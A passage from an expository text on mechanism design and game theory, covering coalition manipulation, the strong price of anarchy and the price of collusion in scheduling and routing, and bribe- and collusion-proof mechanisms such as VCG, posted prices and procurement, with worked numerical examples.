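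Now suppose three residents value the pool at 10, three at 3 and four at 0. The total is 39, so the town does not build it. The mechanism still charges 3 to each of the four residents who value it at 0, to keep people who value it at 3 honest when the decision is close. If everyone reports 0, the town still does not build the pool, and nobody is charged.

Bierbrauer and Hellwig first show that if the mechanism treats all residents alike, payments can depend only on whether the town builds the pool. Suppose it does not build, and one resident lowers their report to 0. The decision stays the same, and so does that resident's payment, since otherwise they could gain by misreporting alone. Nobody else's payment can change either, because if it did, the resident could help someone else at no cost by lying in one of the two situations. Lowering all the reports to 0 one at a time therefore leaves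 every payment unchanged, and once all reports are 0, the residents are identical and pay the same amount. If the town builds, the same argument works with everyone raising their reports to the maximum.

Suppose everyone pays $P^1$ if the town builds the pool and $P^0$ if it does not. A resident then supports building if their value for the pool exceeds $P^1-P^0$. The mechanism can depend only on the number of supporters, and more supporters can never make building less likely.

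To see why, suppose the mechanism builds the pool at values $v$ but not at $v'$, although $v'$ has at least as many supporters. Since the mechanism treats residents alike, we can order them so that everyone who supports building at $v$ also does so at $v'$. Let $A$ be the supporters at $v'$ and $B$ the other residents, who oppose building in both cases. Suppose the members of $A$ have their values from $v'$ and the members of $B$ have theirs from $v$. If the mechanism builds the pool, $B$ can stop it by reporting the values from $v'$. If it does not, $A$ can get the pool by reporting the values from $v$. In either case, a group gains by misreporting and no member has a reason to back out.

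Conversely, every voting mechanism of this kind is safe from manipulation by groups. Supporters and opponents want opposite results, so they could agree on a joint lie only if they held different beliefs about its effect. But then the supporters would do better to vote honestly while the opponents lied. With more than two possible pool sizes, the mechanisms can be more complicated, but they still count votes instead of measuring how much people care.

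The drawback is a loss of efficiency. If each resident pays 4 when the pool is built and nothing otherwise, those who value it at 0 or 3 vote against it. Suppose three of the ten residents value it at 10. Building is then efficient if at least four of the other seven value it at 3, but the pool gets three votes however many of them do. If three votes are enough, the town builds the pool even when the other seven value it at 0, and loses 10 on a pool worth 30. If three votes are not enough, the town forgoes a surplus of 11 when all seven value it at 3 and the pool is worth 51.

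Bierbrauer and Hellwig mention that charging everyone 1.1 if the town does not build would make residents with a value of 3 vote in favour, because the pool then costs each resident only 2.9 more than going without it. With three residents at 10, the town can make the efficient decision by requiring seven votes. But it wastes 11 whenever it does not build, while building the pool anyway would lose at most 10. In this example, the town would do better to charge nothing when it does not build and require only three votes.

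The best threshold depends on what the designer expects before the vote. Bierbrauer and Hellwig note that if supporters are likely to feel strongly and opponents are not, it may be best to provide the public good if a sufficiently large minority votes for it.

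## Does coordination by groups reduce or increase waste?

The town that wanted a pool lost efficiency because its mechanism had to withstand manipulation by groups. But when people share roads or computers under fixed rules, coordination can also help them escape a wasteful arrangement that nobody can improve alone.

Suppose two people each have a job to run on one of two machines. Each job is fast on a different machine, where it takes a short time $\varepsilon$, and takes 1 on the other. Each owner chooses a machine and waits until it has finished every job on it. If both jobs are on their slow machines, both owners wait 1. An owner who moves alone to their fast machine finds the other job there and waits $1+\varepsilon$, so neither moves. If they swap machines, both wait only $\varepsilon$.

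The *price of anarchy* measures such waste as the social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. In scheduling problems the social cost is usually the longest wait, so the price of anarchy here is $1/\varepsilon$, which can be arbitrarily large. Andelman, Feldman and Mansour (2009), in *Strong price of anarchy*, use this example, with any number of machines, to argue for counting only strong Nash equilibria. The *strong price of anarchy* is the same ratio with the worst strong equilibrium in place of the worst Nash equilibrium. The misplaced jobs are not in a strong equilibrium, because both owners gain by swapping. In the only strong equilibrium each job is on the right machine, so the ratio is 1.

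Fiat, Kaplan and colleagues (2007), in *Strong Price of Anarchy for Machine Load Balancing*, suggest that the strong price of anarchy measures only the waste caused by selfishness, not the waste caused by poor coordination. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (2024) separates the same two causes in congestion games. It notes that most research tries to change what agents want, for example with payments, and gives far less attention to how they coordinate.

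The strong price of anarchy never exceeds the ordinary one, but it is defined only if a strong equilibrium exists. Scheduling games always have one. Andelman and colleagues prove this by showing that if an assignment minimizes the longest wait, then the second-longest, and so on, no coalition can deviate from it in a way that benefits all its members.

### Jobs and machines

How much coordination helps depends on how the machines differ. Machines are *identical* if every job takes equally long on all of them, *related* if some are faster than others by a factor that is the same for every job, and *unrelated* if the times can follow any pattern, as in the example above. The table gives the worst cases for $m$ machines. The entries for related machines show only the order of magnitude.

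| Machines | Price of anarchy | Strong price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | $2m/(m+1)$ | $2m/(m+1)$ |
| Related | $\log m/\log\log m$ | $\log m/(\log\log m)^2$ |
| Unrelated | unbounded | $m$ |

For $m$ unrelated machines, Andelman and colleagues proved that the strong price of anarchy lies between $m$ and $2m-1$, and Fiat and colleagues showed that it is exactly $m$. In a strong equilibrium, the shortest wait on any machine is at most OPT, the longest wait in the best assignment. Otherwise all the owners would gain by switching together to the best assignment.

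Suppose that when the machines are ranked by their waits, two neighbours differ by more than OPT. Everyone on the machines above this gap could move to the machine they use in the best assignment. Those who stay above the gap would then wait at most OPT, because all the old jobs there would have left. Those who move below it would add at most OPT to a machine whose wait was shorter than theirs by more than OPT. All of them would gain, so a strong equilibrium has no such gap. The longest wait is therefore at most $m$ times OPT.

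The bound is tight even with two machines. Suppose job 1 takes 1 on either machine, while job 2 takes 1 on machine 1 and 2 on machine 2. If job 1 runs on machine 1 and job 2 runs on machine 2, the owner of job 2 waits 2. That owner would gain only if the owner of job 1 changed machines, but the owner of job 1 already has the shortest possible wait, so has no reason to move. If the two jobs swapped machines, both owners would wait 1.

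On identical machines, coordination does not improve the worst case. Suppose two machines must run two jobs of 2 hours and two jobs of 1 hour. The best assignment puts a long and a short job on each machine, so everyone waits 3 hours. If both long jobs are on one machine and both short jobs on the other, the waits are 4 and 2 hours. A long job's owner can gain only if a short job moves the other way, and no short job's owner would agree to that. The longest wait is then 4/3 of the longest wait in the best assignment. *Selfish Jobs with Favorite Machines* (2017) reports that this is also the worst ratio for any Nash equilibrium on two identical machines.

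With three or more identical machines, groups can gain by moving together from some Nash equilibria. In an example from Andelman and colleagues, one machine has two jobs of length 5, and each of the other two has a job of length 4 and one of length 3. Nobody gains by moving alone. But if each length-5 job trades places with a length-3 job from a different machine, the wait falls from 10 to 9 for the owners of the length-5 jobs and from 7 to 6 for the owners of the length-3 jobs. *Approximate Strong Equilibrium in Job Scheduling Games* (2014) examines how much a coalition can gain from such moves, and finds that in some settings Nash equilibria are approximately stable against groups as well.

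For related machines, Fiat and colleagues start from the worst known Nash equilibrium. In one version, the fastest machine runs 12 jobs that take 1 each. Machines a quarter as fast run 10 smaller jobs each, which also take 1 each. A job from the fastest machine would take 4 on a slower one, so no owner gains by moving alone. But the 12 owners could move their jobs to 12 different slower machines while three small jobs from each of those machines move to the fastest one. The 12 large jobs would then wait $10+4-3=11$ instead of 12. The 36 small jobs take a quarter as long on the fastest machine, so their owners would wait 9 instead of 10. Fiat and colleagues then make the speeds fall more steeply from one group of machines to the next, so that such swaps no longer benefit everyone who moves. The resulting strong equilibrium is still wasteful, so coordination reduces the waste by a factor of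 only about $\log\log m$.

### How large must the groups be?

Small coalitions may not help at all. In the version of the first example with $m$ machines, every job has its own machine but sits on its neighbour's, in a circle. A job's owner gains by moving home only if the job now occupying that machine leaves too, so all $m$ owners have to move together. The worst case for unrelated machines therefore remains unbounded if coalitions can have at most $k<m$ members. For larger $k$ and $n$ jobs, Fiat and colleagues find that it is of order

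$$\frac{m(n-m+1)}{k-m+1}.$$

With two machines and many jobs, doubling the size of the largest possible coalition therefore roughly halves the worst case.

*Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (2025) finds a similar threshold for batteries that charge through a shared electricity network over $T>2$ periods. Equilibria that resist coalitions of up to $T-2$ members can be infinitely worse than the optimum, because all the batteries may remain uncharged. If an equilibrium resists coalitions of $T-1$ members and prices are ascending, the optimal welfare is at most $T$ times the equilibrium welfare.

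In other games the benefit grows gradually from the start. *Strong Equilibrium in Cost Sharing Connection Games* (Epstein, Feldman and Mansour, 2007) studies players who each need a path through a network and split the cost of each link equally among its users. Suppose $n$ players can use either of two links, which cost 1 and $n$. If they all use the expensive link, each pays 1. A player who moved alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so sharing the expensive link is a Nash equilibrium. It costs $n$ times the optimum, the worst ratio possible for a Nash equilibrium in these games.

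If coalitions of up to $k$ members can form, players may still stay on an expensive link that costs $n/k$, because each pays $1/k$ and $k$ players who moved together would also pay $1/k$ each. The worst case is therefore at least $n/k$, and Epstein and colleagues prove that it is at most $H_k\,n/k$, where $H_k$ is the same sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$ as in cost sharing. When all players can coordinate, the worst case falls from $n$ to $H_n$, which for a thousand players is a drop from 1,000 to about 7.5.

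Coordination removes all the waste if players can divide the costs as they like. Suppose each player offers a contribution to each link, and a link is built if the offers cover its cost. A Nash equilibrium can again cost $n$ times the optimum, but Epstein and colleagues prove that every strong equilibrium is optimal if all the players connect to the same source. The journal version, *Strong equilibrium in cost sharing connection games*, extends this result to any sources and destinations.

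Andelman and colleagues find a small constant bound on the strong price of anarchy when players build the network themselves. Each player's cost is $\alpha$ for every link they buy plus the sum of their distances to all the others, counted in links. Everyone can use a link once someone has bought it. If $\alpha\ge2$, the network with the lowest total cost is a star, in which everyone is linked to one central player. The strong price of anarchy is then at most 2, while some Nash equilibria cost about three times the optimum.

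To see why, suppose every player who buys links is, on average, at least three links away from the other players. The buyers could then jointly rebuild the network by linking themselves to one central player and attaching everybody else to the buyers. No buyer would pay for more links than before, and each would be closer to the other players on average. In a strong equilibrium, some buyer must therefore have an average distance below 3, which is enough to limit the total cost to twice the optimum.

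### A general proof

Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2013), in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, give a general method for proving such bounds. Let $c_i(s)$ be the cost to player $i$ under the strategy profile $s$, let $C(s)$ be the total cost to all players, and let OPT be the lowest possible total. A game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-*coalitionally smooth* if some profile $s^*$ satisfies

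$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\big(s_1,\dots,s_{i-1},\,s^*_i,\dots,s^*_n\big)\;\le\;\lambda\,\mathrm{OPT}+\mu\,C(s)$$

for every profile $s$ and every way of numbering the players. The sum looks at smaller and smaller groups that switch to $s^*$. It counts player 1's cost when everyone switches, player 2's cost when everyone but player 1 switches, and so on.

Suppose $s$ is a strong equilibrium. If all the players considered switching to $s^*$, at least one of them would not gain. Call this player 1. If the others considered switching without player 1, at least one of them would not gain either. Call this player 2, and continue until nobody is left. Each player's cost in $s$ is then no higher than their term in the sum, so

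$$C(s)\le\lambda\,\mathrm{OPT}+\mu\,C(s),\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad C(s)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,\mathrm{OPT}$$

if $\mu<1$.

The connection games with equal shares satisfy the condition with $\lambda=H_n$ and $\mu=0$. Let $s^*$ be the optimal profile, and take a link that costs $c$ and has $r$ users in $s^*$. As with the shares on joining in cost sharing, the payments counted for these users are at most $c, c/2,\dots,c/r$. Any players who have not switched but use the same link can only lower these payments. The payments for each link sum to at most $cH_n$, so the total over all links is at most $H_n$ times OPT.

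The method also works when players produce value instead of incurring costs. Suppose that a player's participation never lowers the total value, and that each player receives at least the amount they add to it. If players switch from $s$ to the optimal profile one at a time, each receives, on switching, at least the resulting rise in the total. These amounts add up to at least the optimal value minus the value in $s$. If $s$ is a strong equilibrium, the players already receive at least this sum, so they achieve at least half the optimum. A Nash equilibrium might achieve only $1/n$ of the optimum.

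Bachrach and colleagues give an example with four friends in a row, A, B, C and D. The friendships between A and B and between C and D are worth 1 each. The friendship between B and C is worth a great deal, but only if both devote all their effort to it. If B spends all their effort on A, and C on D, then B and C would both gain by switching to each other together, but neither can gain by switching alone, however much their friendship could be worth. In games of this kind, where more effort never reduces a friendship's value, every strong equilibrium achieves at least half the maximum total value.

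Since many games have no strong equilibrium, Bachrach and colleagues also study play that never settles down. In each round, a random coalition forms, with small coalitions more likely than large ones, and chooses the strategies that maximise its members' total utility. In a coalitionally smooth game with non-negative utilities, long-run average welfare is at least $1/H_n$ times the guarantee for strong equilibria.

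### When coordination does harm

The strong price of anarchy compares worst cases. Epstein and colleagues show that coordination can also destroy a good equilibrium. In a four-player version of their example, everyone can share a line that costs 101. Player 1 could instead use a private line that costs 100, and player 2 could use one that costs 50. Players 3 and 4 can use another line that costs 50 in total.

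If all four share the common line, each pays 25.25, and nobody gains by leaving alone. But players 3 and 4 can leave together and pay 25 each. Player 2's share of the common line then rises to 50.50, so player 2 leaves for the private line at 50. Player 1 would then have to pay the full 101, so player 1 leaves too and pays 100. The resulting outcome is the only strong equilibrium, and it costs 200 instead of 101. Players 3 and 4 save 0.25 each, while player 1 pays almost four times as much. In the same kind of example with $n$ players, the total rises from about 1 to about $\log n$.

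In this example the players who coordinate at least gain something. If the groups are fixed in advance and each minimises its members' total cost, everyone can lose. Suppose two firms, A and B, each have two vans. West Road and East Road take 4 minutes for every van that uses them, so two vans need 8 minutes each. The bridge and the tunnel take 5 minutes for every van. Each firm has one van with a fixed route and one with a choice:

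- A's fixed van drives along West Road and then over the bridge. A's flexible van can take either West Road or the tunnel.
- B's fixed van drives along East Road and then through the tunnel. B's flexible van can take either East Road or the bridge.

If every driver minimises their own time, A's flexible van stays on West Road, where it needs 8 minutes, because in the tunnel it would meet B's fixed van and need 10. But a dispatcher who minimises firm A's total time sends it through the tunnel, because this adds 2 minutes to its trip and saves A's fixed van 4. Firm B's dispatcher has the same reason to send B's flexible van over the bridge, where it delays A's fixed van by 5 minutes.

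| | Each driver decides | Each firm decides |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible vans | 8 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Fixed vans | 13 minutes | 14 minutes |
| All four vans together | 42 minutes | 48 minutes |

To measure this effect, Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler introduced the *price of collusion*, which is the social cost of the worst equilibrium among the groups divided by the social cost when everyone acts alone. For the vans it is 48/42, or 8/7, and Andelman and colleagues report that in general it can be arbitrarily high. *Revisiting collusion in routing games* (Altman, Kameda and Hayel, 2011) gives a load-balancing example in which merging leaves both the merged players and society as a whole worse off.

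The harm to the vans is consistent with the bounds for strong equilibria. When each driver decides, the result is both optimal and a strong equilibrium, because the flexible vans already have their shortest possible times and would not join any coalition. The strong price of anarchy is therefore 1. The dispatchers move away from this equilibrium because they are willing to slow one van to speed up another, whereas a strong equilibrium rules out only deviations that benefit every member of the coalition.

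The firms' equilibrium, however, is not strong, because all four vans would gain by returning to their original routes together. Strong equilibrium excludes such outcomes because it lets any coalition form, but when the groups are fixed, the firms cannot make agreements with each other. If the firms merged, a single dispatcher would choose the routes that take 42 minutes in total.

### Fleets of drivers

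Fixed groups do not always cause harm. Suppose many drivers travel between the same two places. The motorway always takes 60 minutes, while the shortcut takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. Drivers who decide for themselves all take the shortcut, since it is never slower, and all need 60 minutes. If half took the motorway, the average would fall to 45 minutes. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) notes that the ratio between these averages, 4/3, is the highest possible when delays are linear in traffic, and tries to reduce the waste with an algorithm that coordinates drivers through recommendations.

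Now suppose the drivers belong to $k$ fleets of equal size, and each fleet's controller minimises its own fleet's average travel time. Let $x$ be the share of all traffic that uses the shortcut, and let $f$ be the part of $x$ that belongs to one fleet, also measured as a share of all traffic. An extra car from this fleet spends $60x$ minutes on the shortcut and delays the fleet's other cars there by a total of $60f$ minutes. The controller compares the sum of these times with 60 minutes on the motorway, so $x+f=1$ in equilibrium. Since the fleets are equal, $f=x/k$, and therefore $x=k/(k+1)$.

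| Number of equal fleets | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 minutes |
| 2 | 46.7 minutes |
| 3 | 48.8 minutes |
| 10 | 55.0 minutes |
| Everyone decides alone | 60 minutes |

Fleets help here because each controller takes into account the delays that its cars cause one another. Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang prove in *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks* that fleets never increase the total delay above that of independent drivers if all traffic has the same origin and destination and the network is *series-parallel*, meaning it can be built from single roads by repeatedly joining two networks end to end or side by side. The result holds for any delays that are smooth, convex functions of traffic and never fall as traffic grows. Under these conditions, every bound on the price of anarchy for independent drivers also holds for fleets.

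The proof begins with fleets of equal size, for which Cominetti and colleagues had already shown that total delay does not rise. Bhaskar and colleagues then gradually transfer cars from smaller fleets to larger ones until the fleets have their actual sizes. With linear delays, these transfers never increase total delay. In the example, cars average 46.7 minutes when the two fleets are equal, but 45.6 when one fleet has 80% of the cars. Bhaskar and colleagues complete the proof by showing that other convex delays cannot produce a worse ratio than linear ones.

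They also prove that, on the same networks, the price of anarchy for $k$ fleets is at most $k$. For independent drivers, it can grow without bound as delays respond more steeply to traffic, even on two parallel roads. But in general networks, the price of anarchy can be unbounded even with two fleets, according to Harks in *Stackelberg Strategies and Collusion in Network Games with Splittable Flow*. That paper and *The Impact of Collusion on the Price of Anarchy* both derive upper bounds on the price of anarchy when delays are polynomials in traffic.

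Fleets with different origins and destinations, like the two firms' vans, can do worse than independent drivers even when delays are linear. A controller then has a reason to move cars out of the way of its own fleet and into the way of another fleet.

Many bounds for traffic also assume that delay functions have no negative coefficients, which may not be true of functions that planners estimate from data. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that without this assumption the price of anarchy is unbounded, even for two agents and linear delays that are positive at all relevant traffic levels. For example, if a road takes 1 minute with one car and 60 with two, the straight line through those times has a negative intercept. On roads like this, two drivers can be stuck on routes that take about an hour, although switching together would cut both trips to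 about a minute.

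## What changes when coalition members can pay one another?

A firm's dispatcher will slow down one van to speed up another, because the firm owns both. Participants who can pay one another behave like such a firm. A member who loses from a joint misreport will still take part if the others pay them more than they lose. A coalition $C$ therefore profits whenever its total utility rises:

$$\sum_{i\in C}u_i\big(f(\theta_C',\theta_{-C}),\theta_i\big)\;>\;\sum_{i\in C}u_i\big(f(\theta),\theta_i\big).$$

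Strong group strategy-proofness offers little protection when coalition members can pay one another, as the auction with an occasional lottery showed. In another example from Goldberg and Hartline, 100 users share a cost of 100 through a Moulin mechanism. One user values the service at 0.99, 98 users value it at 1, and the last values it at 100. If everyone is truthful, the first user refuses the price of 1. The price then rises slightly above 1, the 98 users who value the service at 1 leave, and the last user pays the whole 100 for something worth 100. If the first user bids 1 instead, everybody gets the service at 1. The first user loses 0.01 and the last gains 99, so the last can pay the first to bid 1 and both come out ahead.

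### Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms

Suppose a town decides whether to carry out a project. Following Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, let a person's value $v_i$ be the most they would pay to have the project, or, if it is negative, minus the most they would pay to stop it. Let $w_i$ be the value they report. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism goes ahead with the project if the reports add up to at least zero, and gives person $i$ the transfer

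$$t_i=\begin{cases}\sum_{j\ne i}w_j+h_i(w_{-i}) & \text{if the project goes ahead,}\\ h_i(w_{-i}) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The term $h_i$ may be any function of the other people's reports, so person $i$ cannot influence it. If the project goes ahead, person $i$ gets $h_i$ plus the sum of $v_i$ and everyone else's reported values. Person $i$ therefore wants the project exactly when that sum is positive, and a truthful report secures that decision.

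In the *pivotal* version, $h_i=-\max\{\sum_{j\ne i}w_j,\,0\}$. A person pays only if their report changes the decision, and the payment equals everyone else's combined net loss from that change.

Suppose two people value the project at +4 each and a third values it at −10. The total is −2, so the town should not go ahead. If everyone reports truthfully, it doesn't, and the third person pays 8 for stopping it. Now suppose the first two each report +11. The total rises to 12 and the project goes ahead. If either of their reports were removed, the total would still be 1, so neither is pivotal and neither pays. Each liar gains 4 without any payment between them, as in the earlier examples of cost sharing and the pool.

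The lie is risky if the two do not know the third person's value. If that value is −18, the project still goes ahead, but each of the two is now pivotal and pays 7 for something worth 4.

Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, ask whether a better choice of the functions $h_i$ could prevent such manipulation when members can pay one another. They had already shown that every efficient and strategy-proof mechanism for this problem is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, so a designer who wants both properties can vary only the $h_i$.

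For a pair, the answer follows from a short calculation. Fix the outsiders' reports so that they add up to zero. To resist the pair, the mechanism must give them the same combined transfer $K$ whatever they report. If the transfer varied while the decision stayed the same, they would pick the reports that pay more. If it varied with the decision, they would prefer the wrong decision when their combined value is close to zero. Hence

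$$h_1(w_2)+h_2(w_1)=K-\max\{w_1+w_2,\,0\}.$$

Consider reports of 1 and −1:

| Reports of the pair | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | $h_1(1)+h_2(1)=K-2$ |
| −1 and −1 | $h_1(-1)+h_2(-1)=K$ |
| 1 and −1 | $h_1(-1)+h_2(1)=K$ |
| −1 and 1 | $h_1(1)+h_2(-1)=K$ |

The first two left-hand sides contain the same four terms as the last two, but the first two add up to $2K-2$ and the last two to $2K$, so no functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ can satisfy all four conditions.

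Green and Laffont extend the result to any fixed coalition size of two or more. For example, a designer who is worried only about coalitions of exactly ten still cannot find an efficient and strategy-proof mechanism that resists them.

Green and Laffont find that small coalitions usually have little to gain in a large population. Suppose the reports of everyone outside the coalition add up to a normally distributed total with mean zero and variance equal to the population size. In a large population, the coalition then does best if each member reports roughly the whole coalition's value for the project. Ten people who each value the project at 1 would each report 10. In a population of one million, this raises the chance of the project by less than four percentage points, and the expected gain is only about 0.016 per member. Green and Laffont prove that, as the population grows, it becomes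 very unlikely that any coalition smaller than about the sixth root of the population can gain more than a given amount per member. (Their introduction mentions the square root, but the proof covers only the sixth.) The sixth root of a million is ten, so the theorem covers only small coalitions. For larger ones, they argue informally that members will be tempted to free-ride, that gross exaggeration is conspicuous, and that the authorities can infiltrate a big group.

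### Bribes

Efficiency is a demanding requirement, but giving it up does little to help a designer resist bribery, as Schummer (2000) shows in *Manipulation through Bribes*. A rule is *bribe-proof* if it is strategy-proof and no participant can pay another to misreport so that both end up better off. The definition considers only two people at a time, only one of whom misreports.

Schummer's main theorem covers rules with finitely many outcomes on connected domains, where a continuous path of admissible types links any two types. Under a bribe-proof rule on such a domain, nobody's report can affect anybody else's payoff. This remains true even if most of each bribe is lost before it reaches the recipient.

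The reason is that a small lie costs almost nothing. Goldberg and Hartline make this precise for participants who each want a single service. Hold the other bids fixed, and let $x(b)$ be the probability that participant $i$ gets the service with a bid of $b$. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, a participant with value $b$ who bids $b'$ loses at most

$$(b'-b)\big(x(b')-x(b)\big).$$

If nobody can profitably bribe $i$, then no other participant $j$ gains more than this from the lie. Now divide the interval from $b$ to $b'$ into $k$ equal steps and apply the bound to each step. Adding up the steps, $j$'s total gain is at most

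$$\frac{(b'-b)\big(x(b')-x(b)\big)}{k}.$$

Since $k$ can be as large as we like, $j$ gains nothing when $i$'s bid changes from $b$ to $b'$. The same argument applies to the change back from $b'$ to $b$, so $j$ loses nothing either.

Some useful rules pass the test. In one of Schummer's examples, two people have neighbouring offices, and noise from the first person's air conditioner bothers the second person as much as losing 1 unit of money would. The first person may switch it on if they pay the second person 1 unit. The second person is then equally well off whether it is on or off, so they have no reason to bribe anyone.

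The median rule is also bribe-proof if people choose a point on a line and everyone's loss equals their distance from it. A median voter who moves the outcome away from their ideal point loses at least as much as anyone else gains. But the rule fails if only whole numbers are available. A median voter with an ideal point of 1.4 prefers 1 to 2 by only 0.2, while someone with an ideal point of 3 would gain 1 from the change and could easily bribe them to make it. The rule also fails if some people care more than others about distance.

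These exceptions depend on a narrow range of preferences. Schummer calls a domain monotonically closed if, for any admissible preference and any outcome, there is another admissible preference that values this outcome more highly relative to all others. On a connected, monotonically closed domain with finitely many outcomes, only constant rules are bribe-proof. If people may attach any value to the town's project, for example, the town must always carry it out or never do so.

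### Posted prices

When each participant either gets a service or does not, only posted prices resist bribes. By the argument above, $j$'s payoff does not depend on $i$'s bid, whatever $j$'s value is, so the price $j$ faces cannot depend on $i$'s bid either. Goldberg and Hartline conclude that a mechanism is $t$-truthful for some $t\ge2$ if and only if it offers every participant a take-it-or-leave-it price that does not depend on anyone's bid. A mechanism that resists collusion by every pair therefore resists collusion by coalitions of any size, because no member's bid can change another member's price.

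Posted prices can be expensive for the seller. In the auction with bidders who value the object at 10, 8 and 3, a seller who knows nothing about these values can offer it to only one bidder, chosen without looking at the bids. If the seller offered it to two, both might accept. Goldberg and Hartline prove that no such mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction of the attainable welfare when the number of bidders is large.

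Profit can suffer even if the seller has unlimited copies, as with software. Suppose all buyers share a value $V$ between 1 and $h$, and $V$ exceeds any $v$ from 1 up to, but not including, $h$ with probability $1/v$. Any posted price $p$ between 1 and $h$ earns $p\cdot\frac1p=1$ per buyer on average. A seller who could learn $V$ from the bids would charge $V$ and earn $1+\ln h$ on average. With $h=1{,}000$ this is about 7.9, so any posted price earns, for some values of $V$, at most about an eighth of what the best single price would.

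As an alternative, Goldberg and Hartline propose mechanisms that are $t$-truthful only with high probability. In their mechanism for selling software, the seller lists prices, each a fixed multiple of the last, and counts how many bidders would pay each one. The seller rounds each count down to a number on a randomly shifted grid, such as $2^{y},2^{1+y},2^{2+y},\dots$, where $y$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The seller then charges the price that would raise the most money according to the rounded counts.

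A small coalition can rarely change a rounded count. If 1,000 bidders would pay some price, ten colluders can move the count only to between 990 and 1,010. The chance that a grid point falls in this range is $\log_2(1010/990)$, or about 3%. If each price is also double the previous one, the auction always earns at least a quarter of what the best single price would.

The coalition must be unable to change the rounded count at any price the auction considers. If the auction considers only prices with at least $\ell$ buyers, the chance that a coalition of $t$ members can profit is at most of order $t/\ell$. A similar auction for $k$ identical objects achieves a constant fraction of the attainable welfare, and the chance of successful collusion is of order $t/k$. Neither auction helps a seller with a single object.

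### Procurement from a cartel

*Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* (Hagen, 2023) studies the reverse case, in which a buyer wants many identical units. Each supplier's cost per additional unit rises with the quantity, and only the supplier knows by how much. If suppliers can pay one another and also trade units, the only collusion-proof mechanism offers everyone the same fixed price per unit, possibly with lump-sum payments. Fixed prices that differ between suppliers are not collusion-proof. If supplier A gets 9 per unit and supplier B gets 7, B will not sell the buyer a unit that costs 8 to make, but A can pay B 8.50 to make it and sell it to the buyer for 9.

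If suppliers can exchange neither money nor units, strong group strategy-proofness is enough to prevent profitable joint misreports, but it still restricts payments. A strategy-proof mechanism must pay a supplier the same for the same quantity, given the others' reports, since the supplier would otherwise pick the report that pays more. Under strong group strategy-proofness, a joint misreport that leaves every member's quantity unchanged must also leave their payments unchanged.

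This rigidity rules out efficiency. Suppose the buyer wants a fixed number of units and two suppliers compete for the whole order. Supplier 1 is paid $a$ whenever it fills the order and $b$ whenever supplier 2 does. Let $c$ be supplier 1's cost. If supplier 2's cost is higher, supplier 1 should get the order, and will report truthfully only if $a-c\ge b$. If supplier 2's cost is lower, supplier 2 should get it, and supplier 1 will report truthfully only if $b\ge a-c$. Efficiency requires both conditions to hold for every possible $c$, but they hold together only when $c=a-b$.

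If suppliers are also free to refuse, the buyer may end up with no units. Limited capacities allow only finitely many ways to divide the production, each with fixed payments, so a supplier whose cost exceeds the largest payment will supply nothing.

The buyer can still let the price vary. Hagen describes all strongly group strategy-proof mechanisms that treat suppliers alike and pay everyone the same price per unit. They work like a Moulin mechanism with falling prices. Suppose the buyer offers three suppliers a price of 9 if all take part, 7 if two do and 5 if only one does. Their costs for the first unit are 4, 6 and 9.10. The third refuses 9, and the other two accept 7. As in cost sharing, the third could help the others only by accepting 9 and losing 0.10, so the mechanism is safe from coalitions only if their members can't make side payments. Hagen also proves that a single fixed price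 does at least as well for the buyer on average if suppliers' costs are independent draws from the same distribution and every unit is worth the same to the buyer.

### When colluders do not know each other's types

So far, the two people in a bribe have known each other's preferences. If they don't, a bribe can attract impostors, like the bidder with a value of 3 who had reason to pose as a serious rival. The side agreement then has to give its members a reason to be honest about their preferences.

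Schummer describes work by Crémer (1996) on whether pairs can manipulate a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism with two outcomes if their side agreement must itself be strategy-proof. Some of these mechanisms cannot be manipulated by any pair, but each can be manipulated by at least one group of three. Two members of such a group, however, can always manipulate its side agreement.

Laffont and Martimort turned this into a general model in 1997 and 2000, and *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) extends it. The participants learn their types, and the designer proposes a mechanism, which they accept or reject. After they decide, an outside organiser proposes a side contract. The members report their types to the organiser, who decides what they will tell the designer and how much they will pay one another. The side contract must give members a reason to be honest and to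 join, and its payments must balance. The organiser, like the designer, therefore has to leave people some profit to make them reveal what they know.

Che and Kim show how a designer can exploit this. Suppose a buyer needs one job done by one of two suppliers, whose costs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the lower bidder gets the job and receives the higher bid, so the buyer pays 2/3 on average if both suppliers bid their true costs. But the suppliers can agree beforehand that one of them will bid 1, and the buyer then pays 1.

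Instead, the buyer can pay a fixed 2/3 to the *losing* bidder, who must pay the winner the winner's own bid to do the job. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost $\theta$ bids $\frac12+\frac13\theta$. With costs of 0.3 and 0.6, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The first supplier does the job for 0.6 and makes a profit of 0.3, while the second keeps the remaining 0.07 or so. The buyer always pays 2/3 and the supplier with the lower cost always does the job, so the suppliers cannot raise their total profit by colluding.

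Che and Kim call this "selling the firm to the coalition". Their general construction starts from any mechanism that would work without collusion. Let $q(\theta)$ be its decision, $v(q)$ the designer's benefit, $t_i$ its transfers and $V$ the designer's expected payoff. If participants care only about expected payoffs and their types are independent, new transfers $\hat t_i$ exist such that

$$\mathbb E[\hat t_i\mid\theta_i]=\mathbb E[t_i\mid\theta_i]\qquad\text{and}\qquad v(q(\theta))-\sum_i\hat t_i(\theta)=V\ \text{ for every }\theta.$$

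The first condition keeps every type's expected transfer the same as before, so participants still want to join and report truthfully. The second ensures that the designer gets exactly $V$ whatever the coalition reports.

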